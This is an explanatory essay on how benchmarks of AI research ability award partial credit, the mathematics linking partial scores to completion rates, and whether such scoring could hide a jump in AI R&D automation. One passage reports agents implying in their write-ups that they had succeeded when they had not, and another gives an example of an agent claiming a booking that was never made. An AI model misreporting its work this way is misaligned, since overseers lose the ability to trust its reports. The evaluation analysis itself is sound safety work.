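# Partial-Credit Scoring in Tests of AI Research Ability, and the Capability Thresholds It Can Hide

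## What the tests measure and why their scores might mislead

AI companies, and the independent organisations that check on them, test whether AI systems can do AI research. Each task is a piece of the work that researchers and engineers do, such as repairing a training program or raising a model's accuracy, and a grader marks the result. Many of these tests give *partial credit*, meaning marks for an attempt that meets some but not all of a task's requirements. Average scores then tend to rise steadily from one model to the next. But if results that almost work are useless, scores can climb for a long time while the systems produce no useful research, until one more modest improvement turns a large share of the failures into finished work.

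The systems under test are AI agents. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model together with software, known as a harness, that lets it open files, write and run code, read error messages and try again, often for hours without a person stepping in. A score belongs to the model and harness together, and a better harness can raise it substantially. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a security test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws, then 71% in a single attempt after other researchers built a new harness. Evaluators use the word *elicitation* for the prompting, tools, compute and training that bring out what a model can do.

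AI R&D is research and development on AI itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code and collecting data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. The paper counts any use of AI in these stages as automation. People worry mainly about a stricter sense of *AI R&D automation*, in which AI systems do the work with little or no human help.

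*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by a Georgetown University think tank, gives two reasons for concern about AI doing AI research. People would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to react to its results. Improvements might also compound, with each generation of AI building a better one faster. The participants disagreed widely about how likely that is, but most thought it possible enough to prepare for now.

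A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would call for stronger safeguards. Several companies list automating AI research as one such capability. Governments can also use the results. Chan and colleagues point out that policymakers may have to decide what companies must report, or whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research.

These decisions are close. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She relies on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Mowshowitz (2026),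 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate has capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it and have to rely on published test scores.

### How a test runs

Most of the terms used here appear in Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. The agent works on it in an *environment*, which consists of the files, tools and computers it can use. Each try at the task is an *attempt*, and evaluators run several because an agent's results vary between runs. A *grader* then scores the attempt. It may be a program that runs checks, a human expert, or another AI model working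 from a *rubric*, a list of criteria that often carry different weights. A good grader checks what the agent did, not just what it claims to have done. If the agent reports that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation, the agent has failed.

*REE* (Xuan, 2026) gives agents up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution to a scientific problem. One agent beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and another did so on 81%.

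An invented task, much smaller, is enough to show where the scoring can go wrong. A program trains a small AI model in 60 minutes. The agent must make the program faster without changing its results, so the trained model has to give the same predictions as before. The grader makes five checks worth 20 points each, and all five are indispensable:

- the new program runs to the end;
- it uses no more memory than the old one;
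- it can resume after an interruption, as the old one could;
- it finishes in 30 minutes or less;
- the trained model's predictions match the original's on a fixed set of inputs.

One attempt cuts the run to 20 minutes by having the program load each batch of data while it is still processing the previous one. The idea is sound, but the incoming batch sometimes overwrites part of the previous one in memory, so the model trains on scrambled data and makes wrong predictions. The attempt passes four checks and fails the last, which earns it 80 out of 100 under partial credit and 0 under all-or-nothing scoring. It is a *near miss*, a high partial score on a task that the agent did not complete. It would count as a failure in the *completion rate*, the share of attempts that meet every indispensable requirement.

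Anthropic sets a task much like this one for every model it releases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks, so a fast but corrupted run doesn't count as a success. Anthropic adds that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers shouldn't take it as a speed-up of real training.

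### Four things called a threshold

People in this field use the word "threshold" for at least four different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A grader's *pass mark*, which the evaluator chooses, is the lowest score that counts as a success. Anthropic describes graders that compare a weighted total with a pass mark, graders that require every part to pass, and mixtures of the two. The same corrupted training program passes if the pass mark is 70 and fails if it is 100.

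The point at which completion rises steeply depends on how the requirements combine as models improve, rather than on anyone's choice. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has an 80% chance of passing each check, independently of the others. It averages 80 points, but it passes all five checks, and so completes the task, only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

| Average partial score | Completion rate with 5 requirements | Completion rate with 20 requirements |
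|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8% | below 0.01% |
| 70 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 80 | 33% | 1% |
| 90 | 59% | 12% |
| 99 | 95% | 82% |

With five requirements, the completion rate rises faster as the average score increases, but it doesn't jump sharply. With twenty, it stays near zero until the average score passes 80, and most of the rise comes after 90. Real requirements are seldom independent in this way, so these numbers illustrate the effect and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

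The *usefulness threshold* is the quality below which a result has no value to its user. It varies with the user. A team about to train its final model needs correct predictions, so the corrupted program is useless to it, and harmful if the fault goes unnoticed. A team that is only screening ideas might accept predictions that are very slightly off. The threshold can also require qualities that the grader doesn't check. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, found that agents of early 2025 often wrote code that functioned correctly but was hard to use as it stood, because of thin tests, bad formatting or poor general quality.

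A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, named in a company's safety framework, that triggers further safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for AI R&D, which is reached if the company's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. Neither condition is a test score, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

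An agent that completed the training-program task every time could still be far from able to replace a research staff. Yet agents that fail one attempt in three might double the pace of progress, as long as researchers can easily spot the failures. A company could therefore set its pass mark at 70, find that completion rises fastest above 80 and that nothing below 100 is usable, and still learn very little from these figures about its capability threshold.

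Critics of partial credit fear a *hidden threshold*, a level of ability at which completion or usefulness rises steeply while the reported score rises only steadily.

### The argument in five premises

1. Tests of AI research ability reward parts of tasks.
2. Completion can rise steeply while partial scores rise steadily.
3. Incomplete results are worth little.
4. The partial scores that evaluators report do not show how near the steep rise is.
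5. Completing the tasks adds up to a jump in research automation.

A *jump* here is a large rise in completion or real-world effect over a small increase in compute, research effort or partial score. AI R&D automation could jump without any warning in the reported scores, so safeguards that wait for such a warning could come too late.

The argument depends on every premise. If incomplete results were valuable, for instance, their value would rise along with the scores, and little about it would be surprising.

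Many tests, but not all, reward parts of tasks, and this is easy to check. More tests may do so in the future, since Toner and colleagues expect evaluators to score the more sophisticated research tasks by degree of accomplishment.

Premise 2 is a mathematical claim about what *can* happen, so the one example in the table above is enough to prove it. Whether real models behave this way is an empirical question. In one small case, the essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models spanning three years on reproducing an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper, and marked each attempt against 14 requirements. The number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, yet almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5. Some attempts failed narrowly, including one in which a missing minus sign turned two opponents in a game into partners.

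This is a single task with three attempts per model, but it fits the premise that partial credit can hide a capability threshold. The source draws the opposite conclusion, because the partial scores showed progress years before the pass-or-fail result changed, and anyone watching only completions would have been more surprised. The long dispute over "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, concerns much the same issue. Partial credit does give some warning, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it to predict when a model will complete the task.

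Premise 4 concerns that doubt and has a mathematical part and a factual part. The mathematical part is that agents with the same average score can have very different completion rates. Suppose two agents both average 80 on the training-program task. One corrupts the output and scores 80 on every attempt, so its completion rate is zero. The other completes four attempts in five and scores zero on the fifth, so its completion rate is 80%. The factual part is whether evaluators publish only the average. Some already publish more. *ClawForge* (2026), *Bank-World* (2026) and *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which all test agents on practical computer work, report a completion rate alongside the partial score.

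Even a published completion rate measures only the current model, not the next one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that advance warning depends on an easier precursor ability appearing well before the dangerous one, and that nobody has shown this has to happen. The two abilities could appear at the same time, or so close together that both emerge between one round of testing and the next.

Premise 3, that incomplete results are worth little, is an empirical claim and looks doubtful as a general rule. An engineer who noticed the overwritten data might repair the corrupted program in ten minutes and keep the threefold speed-up. The value of an incomplete result depends heavily on how easy the fault is to notice. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. The best agent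 achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once they accounted for how much its method slowed training. The agents also implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded where they had not, so people had to check everything. A partial gain may well be worth less than the expert time needed to verify it.

Premise 5 is also empirical, and the argument depends on it most, because it extends results on test tasks to real research. Chan and colleagues note that current tests lean towards software engineering and neglect the choice of what to investigate. Agents' abilities are also uneven within engineering. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures in which agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. If the slowest part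 of the work sets the pace of the whole, a sudden rise in completion on one kind of task would speed up research only until the next bottleneck. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports, as a tentative finding, that open-ended projects remain hard for the best agents. A jump in real-world research would probably require several of these abilities to improve sharply at about the same time, or one of them to be the last remaining bottleneck.

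## How benchmarks award partial credit

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Benchmarks that give partial credit use different rules, and the corrupted training program described above could earn anything from zero to a clear pass depending on the rule.

The rules are easier to compare if that program has a longer mark sheet, with the five indispensable checks plus five that are only desirable: readable code, useful comments, unchanged log files, no leftover temporary files, and a short note on what changed. The submission, which cuts the run from 60 minutes to 20, now meets nine of the ten criteria but still fails the check on predictions.

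### Weighted averages

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The agent submits its own code with a script that should reproduce the results, and the evaluators run that script on a fresh machine. An AI judge then grades the attempt against a rubric that one of the paper's authors helped to write.

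The rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. This divides into narrower requirements, which divide again, until each one at the bottom is a single pass-or-fail item that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 such items. Every requirement has a weight relative to its neighbours, and scores pass up the tree as weighted averages:

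score of a requirement = sum of (weight × score) over its parts ÷ sum of the weights

If a rubric has two branches with weights of 3 and 1, and an agent scores 40% on the heavier branch and 100% on the lighter one, its total is 55%. Failing an item lowers the total by at most that item's share of the weight. With equal weights, the corrupted program scores 90%. If the predictions carried half the total weight, the program would still score 50%.

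Some items in PaperBench's rubric cover the code, some cover whether it ran, and some cover whether the results match the paper's. Starace and colleagues note that the results items would be enough, since replication means matching the results. They added the others so that performance on the benchmark "improves incrementally". So when PaperBench scores rise smoothly, it is partly because the rubric was designed to produce gradual gains.

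In April 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main test, at 21%. That figure is now only of historical interest.

### Scores measured against known solutions

Some tasks come with a natural measure, such as running time or prediction error, and need no rubric. RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems, consists of seven tasks of this kind, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe all seven, and one is very close to the invented task: make a training script run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour. The raw score there is the logarithm of the running time. To put different tasks on one scale, RE-Bench sets the starting solution at 0 and an expert's reference solution at 1:

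score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

An agent that beats the reference scores above 1. If the reference program takes 15 minutes, the corrupted program, at 20 minutes, scores log(60/20) ÷ log(60/15), or 0.79. Using plain minutes instead of logarithms would give 40 ÷ 45, or 0.89. These scores assume that the grader measures only running time. A grader that rejects any program with changed predictions would give the corrupted program 0, the same score as leaving the script unchanged.

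Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, use a scale with more room at the top. Each of their 140 tasks asks an agent to invent a better version of one component of a machine-learning system, such as its training objective, and then tests the invention in at least three settings. The agent can see the code of several human methods. The worst of these marks 0 on the scale and the best marks 0.5, so that the upper half is for results that no human method in the set has reached. For measures without a natural ceiling, their formula simplifies to

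score = (3^g − 1) ÷ (3^g + 1)

where g is the agent's gain over the worst human method, as a multiple of the best human method's gain. Matching the best method means g = 1, which gives 0.5. Measures with a ceiling, such as accuracy, have a different formula. It takes the agent's progress from the worst method towards the ceiling, as a fraction, and raises it to whatever power puts the best human method at 0.5.

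Lyu and colleagues take a weighted average of the measures within each setting, then combine the settings using a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. Setting scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a zero in any setting makes the score for the whole task zero. They say they chose this method so that very good results in one setting can't make up for failure in another.

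The corrupted program scores 0.41 on speed alone, with the original program as the worst method and the 15-minute program as the best. If accuracy counted equally with speed within each setting and its score were zero, the overall score would be about 0.20. If accuracy had its own setting, the overall score would be 0.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 36.0 out of 100, of the five models that Lyu and colleagues tested on the full set. The best human method in each task averaged 42.6. That average is below 50 because different human methods score best on different measures and settings.

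### Points with a pass mark

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) marks answers to research problems in physics, chemistry and biology out of 10, with points for intermediate steps as well as the final answer. An answer with at least 7 points counts as a success, and the headline score is the share of successful answers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for the best score, at 25%. Newer models have since replaced both, so this result doesn't show what today's best systems can do.

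With one point per criterion, the corrupted program gets 9 out of 10 and counts as a success. Partial credit has turned a useless result into a full pass, which is worse than a score of 90, because a reader who sees 90 at least knows something is missing. A pass mark of 7 is safe only if every indispensable criterion is worth more than 3 points. Wang and colleagues tried to calibrate their problems so that a solution scoring 7 or 8 points was successful, and they note that others could use a different pass mark or average the points.

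### Criteria that can zero the score

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) deals with indispensable criteria directly. Its 130 tasks ask agents to search the web and write up what they find, for example five pieces of furniture that meet a list of requirements and fit a budget. The rubrics are trees again, but their authors label each criterion critical or non-critical. At every branching point the score is

- 0, if any critical criterion falls short of full marks;
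- the average of the non-critical criteria, if every critical one has full marks;
- 1, if all the criteria are critical and all have full marks.

The paper calls this "gate-then-average". An agent must meet the critical criteria to earn marks from the others, but meeting them adds no marks. A task's author can also put criteria in sequence, so that an agent that finds the wrong research paper gets no marks for giving the email address of that paper's first author. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, uses the same gate.

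The corrupted program correctly scores 0. The rule still allows partial credit, because failing a critical criterion zeroes only the part of the tree under that criterion's own branching point. If a wardrobe fails one of its critical requirements, the wardrobe scores 0 and the other four pieces of furniture still earn marks. If the total goes over budget, the whole task scores 0. The score therefore depends heavily on where in the tree the author puts each critical criterion.

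Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, started from this rule for a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks and found it too harsh. One task asked for a fourth processor in a diagram of a computer. An agent drew the new circle but put it in the wrong place, and left a related timing diagram as it was. Under the gate that attempt scores 0, although the agent had made real progress. Their replacement is

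score = average of the critical criteria − 0.3 × (1 − average of the non-critical criteria)

with a minimum of 0. Critical criteria now supply the marks, and failures on the rest can take away 30 points at most. Where all the criteria at a branching point have the same label, the score is their plain average.

The corrupted program meets four of its five critical criteria and all the desirable ones, so it scores 80. It would score 0 if the predictions were the only critical criterion, and 90 if all ten criteria were critical. The more criteria an author labels critical, the fewer points a program loses for failing one of them. That may be reasonable for slides, where a person can drag a circle into place in seconds, but it doesn't suit a program that trains a useless model.

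### How METR turns grades into passes and failures

METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, uses some of the same graded results but discards the grades. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

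In the first of the calculation's three steps, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without reliable human times, it relies mostly on experts' estimates.

METR then runs agents on the tasks and records each attempt as a success or a failure. Many tasks allow only those two outcomes. For the others, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. In HCAST, the largest of the three sets of tasks, people had a target score, and agents must reach the same score. In RE-Bench, people had no target and were told to score as high as they could in eight hours, so METR sets the pass mark at the mean score of those who worked for between seven and nine hours.

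The last step fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0) = 0.5. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%.

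A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as new models are tested, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

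Converting scores to pass or fail loses a lot of detail. If the pass mark on a RE-Bench task is the human average of, say, 0.6, an agent that scores 0.59 fails just like one that never got its code to run, and an agent that scores 0.61 passes just like one that beats the reference solution. GPT-4o passed none of its RE-Bench attempts, o1 passed 7%, and o3, which came out about four months after o1, passed 40%. Nobody could tell from GPT-4o's zero whether it was close to the pass mark or far below it.

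In return, METR gets a unit that works for very different tasks, from picking the right file in a few seconds to a 30-hour project. A pass also has a clear meaning: the agent did at least as well as the average skilled person given a working day. Passing still doesn't mean the agent finished the job. If human scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of the people tested would fall below the pass mark. Those people could also use AI tools, which may have raised the mark.

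Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons using graded scores. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours, longer than the 110 minutes they found for o3, a stronger model, under pass-or-fail scoring. They think graded scoring gets more information out of the RE-Bench tasks but exaggerates what recent models can do, because an average score of 50% is easier to reach than matching people in half of attempts. Pass-or-fail scoring has problems with long horizons, and since May 2026 METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

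### The same submission under each rule

For METR's rule, suppose that people who worked on the training program for eight hours got it down to 25 minutes on average.

| Rule | Score of the corrupted program | What would change the score |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | Nothing, while the predictions are indispensable |
| Weighted average (PaperBench) | 90 | 50 if the predictions carried half the weight |
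| Start-to-reference scale (RE-Bench), speed only | 79 | 0 if the grader rejected changed predictions |
| Best human method at 50 (MLS-Bench), speed only | 41 | 20 or 0 if accuracy counted too |
| 7 points out of 10 (FrontierScience) | Pass | Fail if the predictions were worth more than 3 points |
| Gate-then-average (*Mind2Web 2*) | 0 | 83 if the predictions were non-critical |
| Softened gate (PPT-Eval) | 80 | 0 if only the predictions were critical, 90 if everything was |
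| Human average as pass mark (METR), speed only | Pass | Fail if the grader rejected changed predictions |

The last column matters as much as the scores. Almost every rule can give this program a very low mark or a fail, but only if whoever writes the grader realises in advance that the predictions are indispensable and designs the grader accordingly. This is easy enough on a familiar engineering task but harder on open-ended research, where people often discover what was indispensable only after something has gone wrong.

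### The case for partial credit

The benchmark designers know that people want finished work, but they give partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring often gives every weak agent a zero. Gandhi and colleagues make this argument for PowerPoint tasks, which agents usually complete only in part. The argument is stronger for PaperBench, where the best average score was 21%. Requiring complete replication would almost certainly have given every agent in the study a zero, making it impossible to rank them or see whether a better harness helped.

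Graded scores can separate weak models, though the PowerPoint tasks support this less strongly than Gandhi and colleagues suggest. Their paper compares two sizes of the OpenCUA agent. The larger completed 28% of tasks and the smaller 24%, with average partial scores of 42 and 36. Partial credit widens the gap from four points to six, but the larger model scores one-sixth higher on both measures. Partial credit would do more to separate two models that complete no tasks.

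Noise in pass/fail scores is a better argument for partial credit. If one agent completes 5% of tasks and another completes 10%, the weaker agent has a 36% chance of completing none in 20 independent attempts, and the stronger one has a 12% chance. A single round of testing can therefore easily show a tie or rank them in the wrong order. An average over hundreds of small criteria usually varies less. On PaperBench, with three runs per paper, the standard error was below one point for every model in the main test.

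Partial credit also adds noise, because someone has to judge unfinished work. Gandhi and colleagues had people prepare PowerPoint files at known stages of completion, then checked how the rubrics classified them. The rubrics correctly classified all of the files with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. Many of these errors were mix-ups between the two middle categories, and the overall ranking agreed well with human judgement. Even so, the rubrics were least accurate in the middle categories, which are the ones that partial credit adds. Starace and colleagues compared PaperBench's AI judge with human graders and found that it got about 83% of individual items right. Averaging evens out random mistakes of this kind, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently gives too much credit to code that only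 looks right.

For a developer, the strongest reason to award partial credit is diagnosis. Wang and colleagues argue that detailed rubrics show where and why a model fails. On PaperBench, for example, an agent built on OpenAI's o1 scored 43% on the items that concern only the code and 24% on the full rubric, so much of its trouble lay in getting the code to run and produce the right results. Similarly, a developer who learns that the corrupted program failed only on its predictions knows where to look for the fault. Because this information is in the separate marks for each criterion, diagnosis is a good reason to record partial results but a much weaker reason to publish only their average.

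### Why ten points can mean different amounts of progress

If one new model raises a benchmark score from 20 to 30 and a later one raises it from 80 to 90, the scoring rules do not guarantee that the two gains represent equal improvements in ability.

An item's weight seldom reflects its difficulty. Starace and colleagues weighted items by their importance to the paper being replicated, and say that these weights need not reflect how hard the items are to implement. Agents tend to collect the easy points first. In a 36-hour run, o1 gained most of its score in the first hour and then levelled off, while people started slowly and overtook it after 24 hours.

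The scoring formula can give equal improvements unequal points. On MLS-Bench measures without a ceiling, an improvement as large as the best human method's earns 50 points. A second improvement of that size earns 30 more, a third earns 13, and a fourth earns 5. On measures with a ceiling, later improvements can earn more than earlier ones. If the worst human method has an accuracy of 60% and the best has 90%, going from 60% to 70% earns 4 points, and the next three steps of ten percentage points earn 15, 31 and 50. Both choices are defensible, since the last few errors are often the hardest to remove. But a model that improved at a steady pace would appear to slow down on measures without a ceiling and speed up on measures with one.

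The mix of tasks has a similar effect. If 60 out of 100 tasks are about equally hard, a modest improvement that takes a model past that level of difficulty could add nearly 60 points, and the next improvement of the same size might add very few. Designers also choose the mix deliberately. Wang and colleagues discarded or reworked research problems on which OpenAI's own models scored highly, which leaves fewer easy points.

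A higher score is still decent evidence that one model is better than another at the tasks in the set, but the distances between scores are much harder to interpret. Squaring every score, for example, would keep the models in the same order but turn a straight line into a curve. A steady or sudden rise in partial scores therefore doesn't show that ability rose in the same way, which weakens arguments both for and against hidden thresholds.

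Time horizons avoid part of this problem, because an hour of work means something outside the benchmark. But how long a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some routine fixes from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Human time also doesn't always match difficulty for AI. One of those fixes took a maintainer about five minutes, but the models failed it in all of roughly 30 attempts. METR also tracks how long the horizon takes to double, which treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from eight hours to sixteen. That convention fits the past trend well, but that doesn't mean the two steps add equally to an agent's usefulness in research.

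## How partial scores relate to finished work

The completion rates given earlier for tasks with five and twenty independent requirements come from a simple formula. If a task has n indispensable parts worth equal marks, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, its expected partial score is p. To finish the task it must get every part right, and independent probabilities multiply, so

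completion rate = pⁿ

With 20 parts, the completion rate is 12% at a partial score of 90%, 36% at 95%, and 67% at 98%.

The same gain in partial score therefore adds very different amounts of finished work, depending on the starting score. Raising the partial score from 78% to 80% adds about half a percentage point to the completion rate, while raising it from 96% to 98% adds 23 points. The steep part of the curve also moves closer to a perfect score as tasks get more parts. An agent finishes half its attempts when it averages about 0.7 mistakes per attempt, which corresponds to a partial score of 87% on tasks with five parts, 97% on tasks with 20 and 99.3% on tasks with 100.

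The rise looks less abrupt in terms of error rates. To go from finishing 10% of attempts to finishing 90%, an agent must become roughly 20 times less likely to get each part wrong, almost regardless of how many parts there are. That is a large improvement, but on a 20-part task it takes up only the stretch of the partial score between 89 and 99.5%. Whether the rise happens quickly in calendar time depends on how fast error rates fall, and the formula leaves that open. (In the dispute over emergent abilities, researchers apply the same formula to single tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's answer.)

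### Failures that come together

Without independence, the expected partial score is still the average chance of getting a part right, because averages add up whether or not the parts affect each other. The completion rate is no longer fixed. If p now stands for that average chance, all that is certain is

max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) ≤ completion rate ≤ p

The upper limit holds because an agent can't finish more often than it gets its least reliable part right, and that part is no more reliable than the average part. The lower limit holds because every unfinished attempt contains at least one mistake, so the share of unfinished attempts can't be larger than the average number of mistakes per attempt, which is n(1 − p).

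An agent that scores 90% on a 20-part task makes an average of two mistakes per attempt. If it makes exactly two mistakes in every attempt, it never completes the task. If nine attempts in ten are perfect and the tenth gets every part wrong, it completes the task 90% of the time. A 90% score is therefore consistent with any completion rate from 0 to 90%. The lower limit rises above zero only when the score passes 95%, and even at a score of 98% the completion rate could be anywhere from 60 to 98%.

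What the average score leaves out is the number of mistakes in a typical unfinished attempt:

completion rate = 1 − (mistakes per attempt ÷ mistakes per unfinished attempt)

With two mistakes per attempt overall, an agent that makes four in each unfinished attempt completes 50%, and one that makes ten completes 80%.

If parts are independent but some are harder than others, the completion rate is lower than pⁿ, because numbers with a fixed average have their largest product when they are all equal. A completion rate well above pⁿ is therefore evidence that failures cluster, with some attempts or whole tasks going badly wrong while others go entirely right. For a given partial score, clustering means more finished work. Completion also starts rising earlier and more gently than it would if parts were independent, which makes a hidden threshold less likely.

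### Longer tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to the length of a task. Suppose that for every minute of work a human would need, an agent runs the same small risk of a mistake that ruins the attempt. Then its chance of finishing a task that takes a human t minutes is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as METR's 50% time horizon. The formula is pⁿ again, with minutes instead of parts, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

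The half-life model describes each agent with one number, so it makes a testable prediction. The 80% horizon should always be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which was close enough for Ord to attribute the difference to noise. The prediction is less accurate for GPT-5. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, but the model predicts 44 minutes at 80%.

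Both misses are in the same direction, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In METR's tests, GPT-5 either always or never solved about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task on every run, only about 3% of the tasks would have given the same result in all six of the runs that METR usually makes. Ord anticipated this, noting that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, each task can follow its own half-life while the average success rate falls more slowly at long lengths than it would if all tasks shared one half-life.

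A worked case shows how much this matters. Let the risk per minute vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution, so that low-risk tasks are common and very risky ones rare. The average success rate is then

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

and the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that gives 15 minutes, as METR estimated. GPT-5's figures need a somewhat wider spread of difficulty. A distribution picked after seeing the data proves little, but the formula is also the one METR fits to its own results, σ(β × (log h − log t)), with β set to 1. The two approaches are therefore compatible, since METR's curve is roughly what a mixture of Ord's half-lives would look like.

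Another possible explanation is that neither of the 80% horizons above is a precise test. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Both horizons fall in that range, where a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

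Errors in the human times are less of a problem here, because an error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor would cancel out when one horizon is divided by another. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Testing newer models on METR's current tasks won't settle the question. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under the half-life model, its 80% horizon could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 21 hours.

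People don't seem to follow the half-life model. In the human data that Ord examined, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time at around 12 hours. If the risk of failure were constant, the success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. (Ord gives 6%, apparently because he halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) He suggests that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, though a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce a similar curve.

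### How sudden is the rise in time?

The half-life model also gives an estimate of how long the rise in success rate takes, which pⁿ leaves open. For a task of fixed length, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% as the half-life grows about 22-fold, or 4.5 doublings. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, which Ord used, this would take about two and a half years. He estimates that agents reach 80% reliability at a given task length about a year after they reach 50%, and 99% about four years after they reach 50%. The rise takes longer when tasks vary. Under the mixed formula above, it requires an 81-fold increase in the horizon, or 6.3 doublings, which would take more than three and a half years.

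That is a gradual rise if the doubling time is right, but progress has since been faster. According to Cotra, the record horizon went from about five hours to about 12 in the two and a half months between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That implies a doubling every two months, and at that rate 4.5 doublings would take nine months, though the confidence interval is too wide to rely on this estimate. Because many small risks multiply, the completion rate curves sharply when plotted against the partial score, but how long companies and governments have to react depends mostly on the speed of the underlying progress.

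*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the optimistic version of the same argument. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% success rate is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p). That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of 0.9 percentage points, which might suggest that progress was levelling off, even though the agent could now complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

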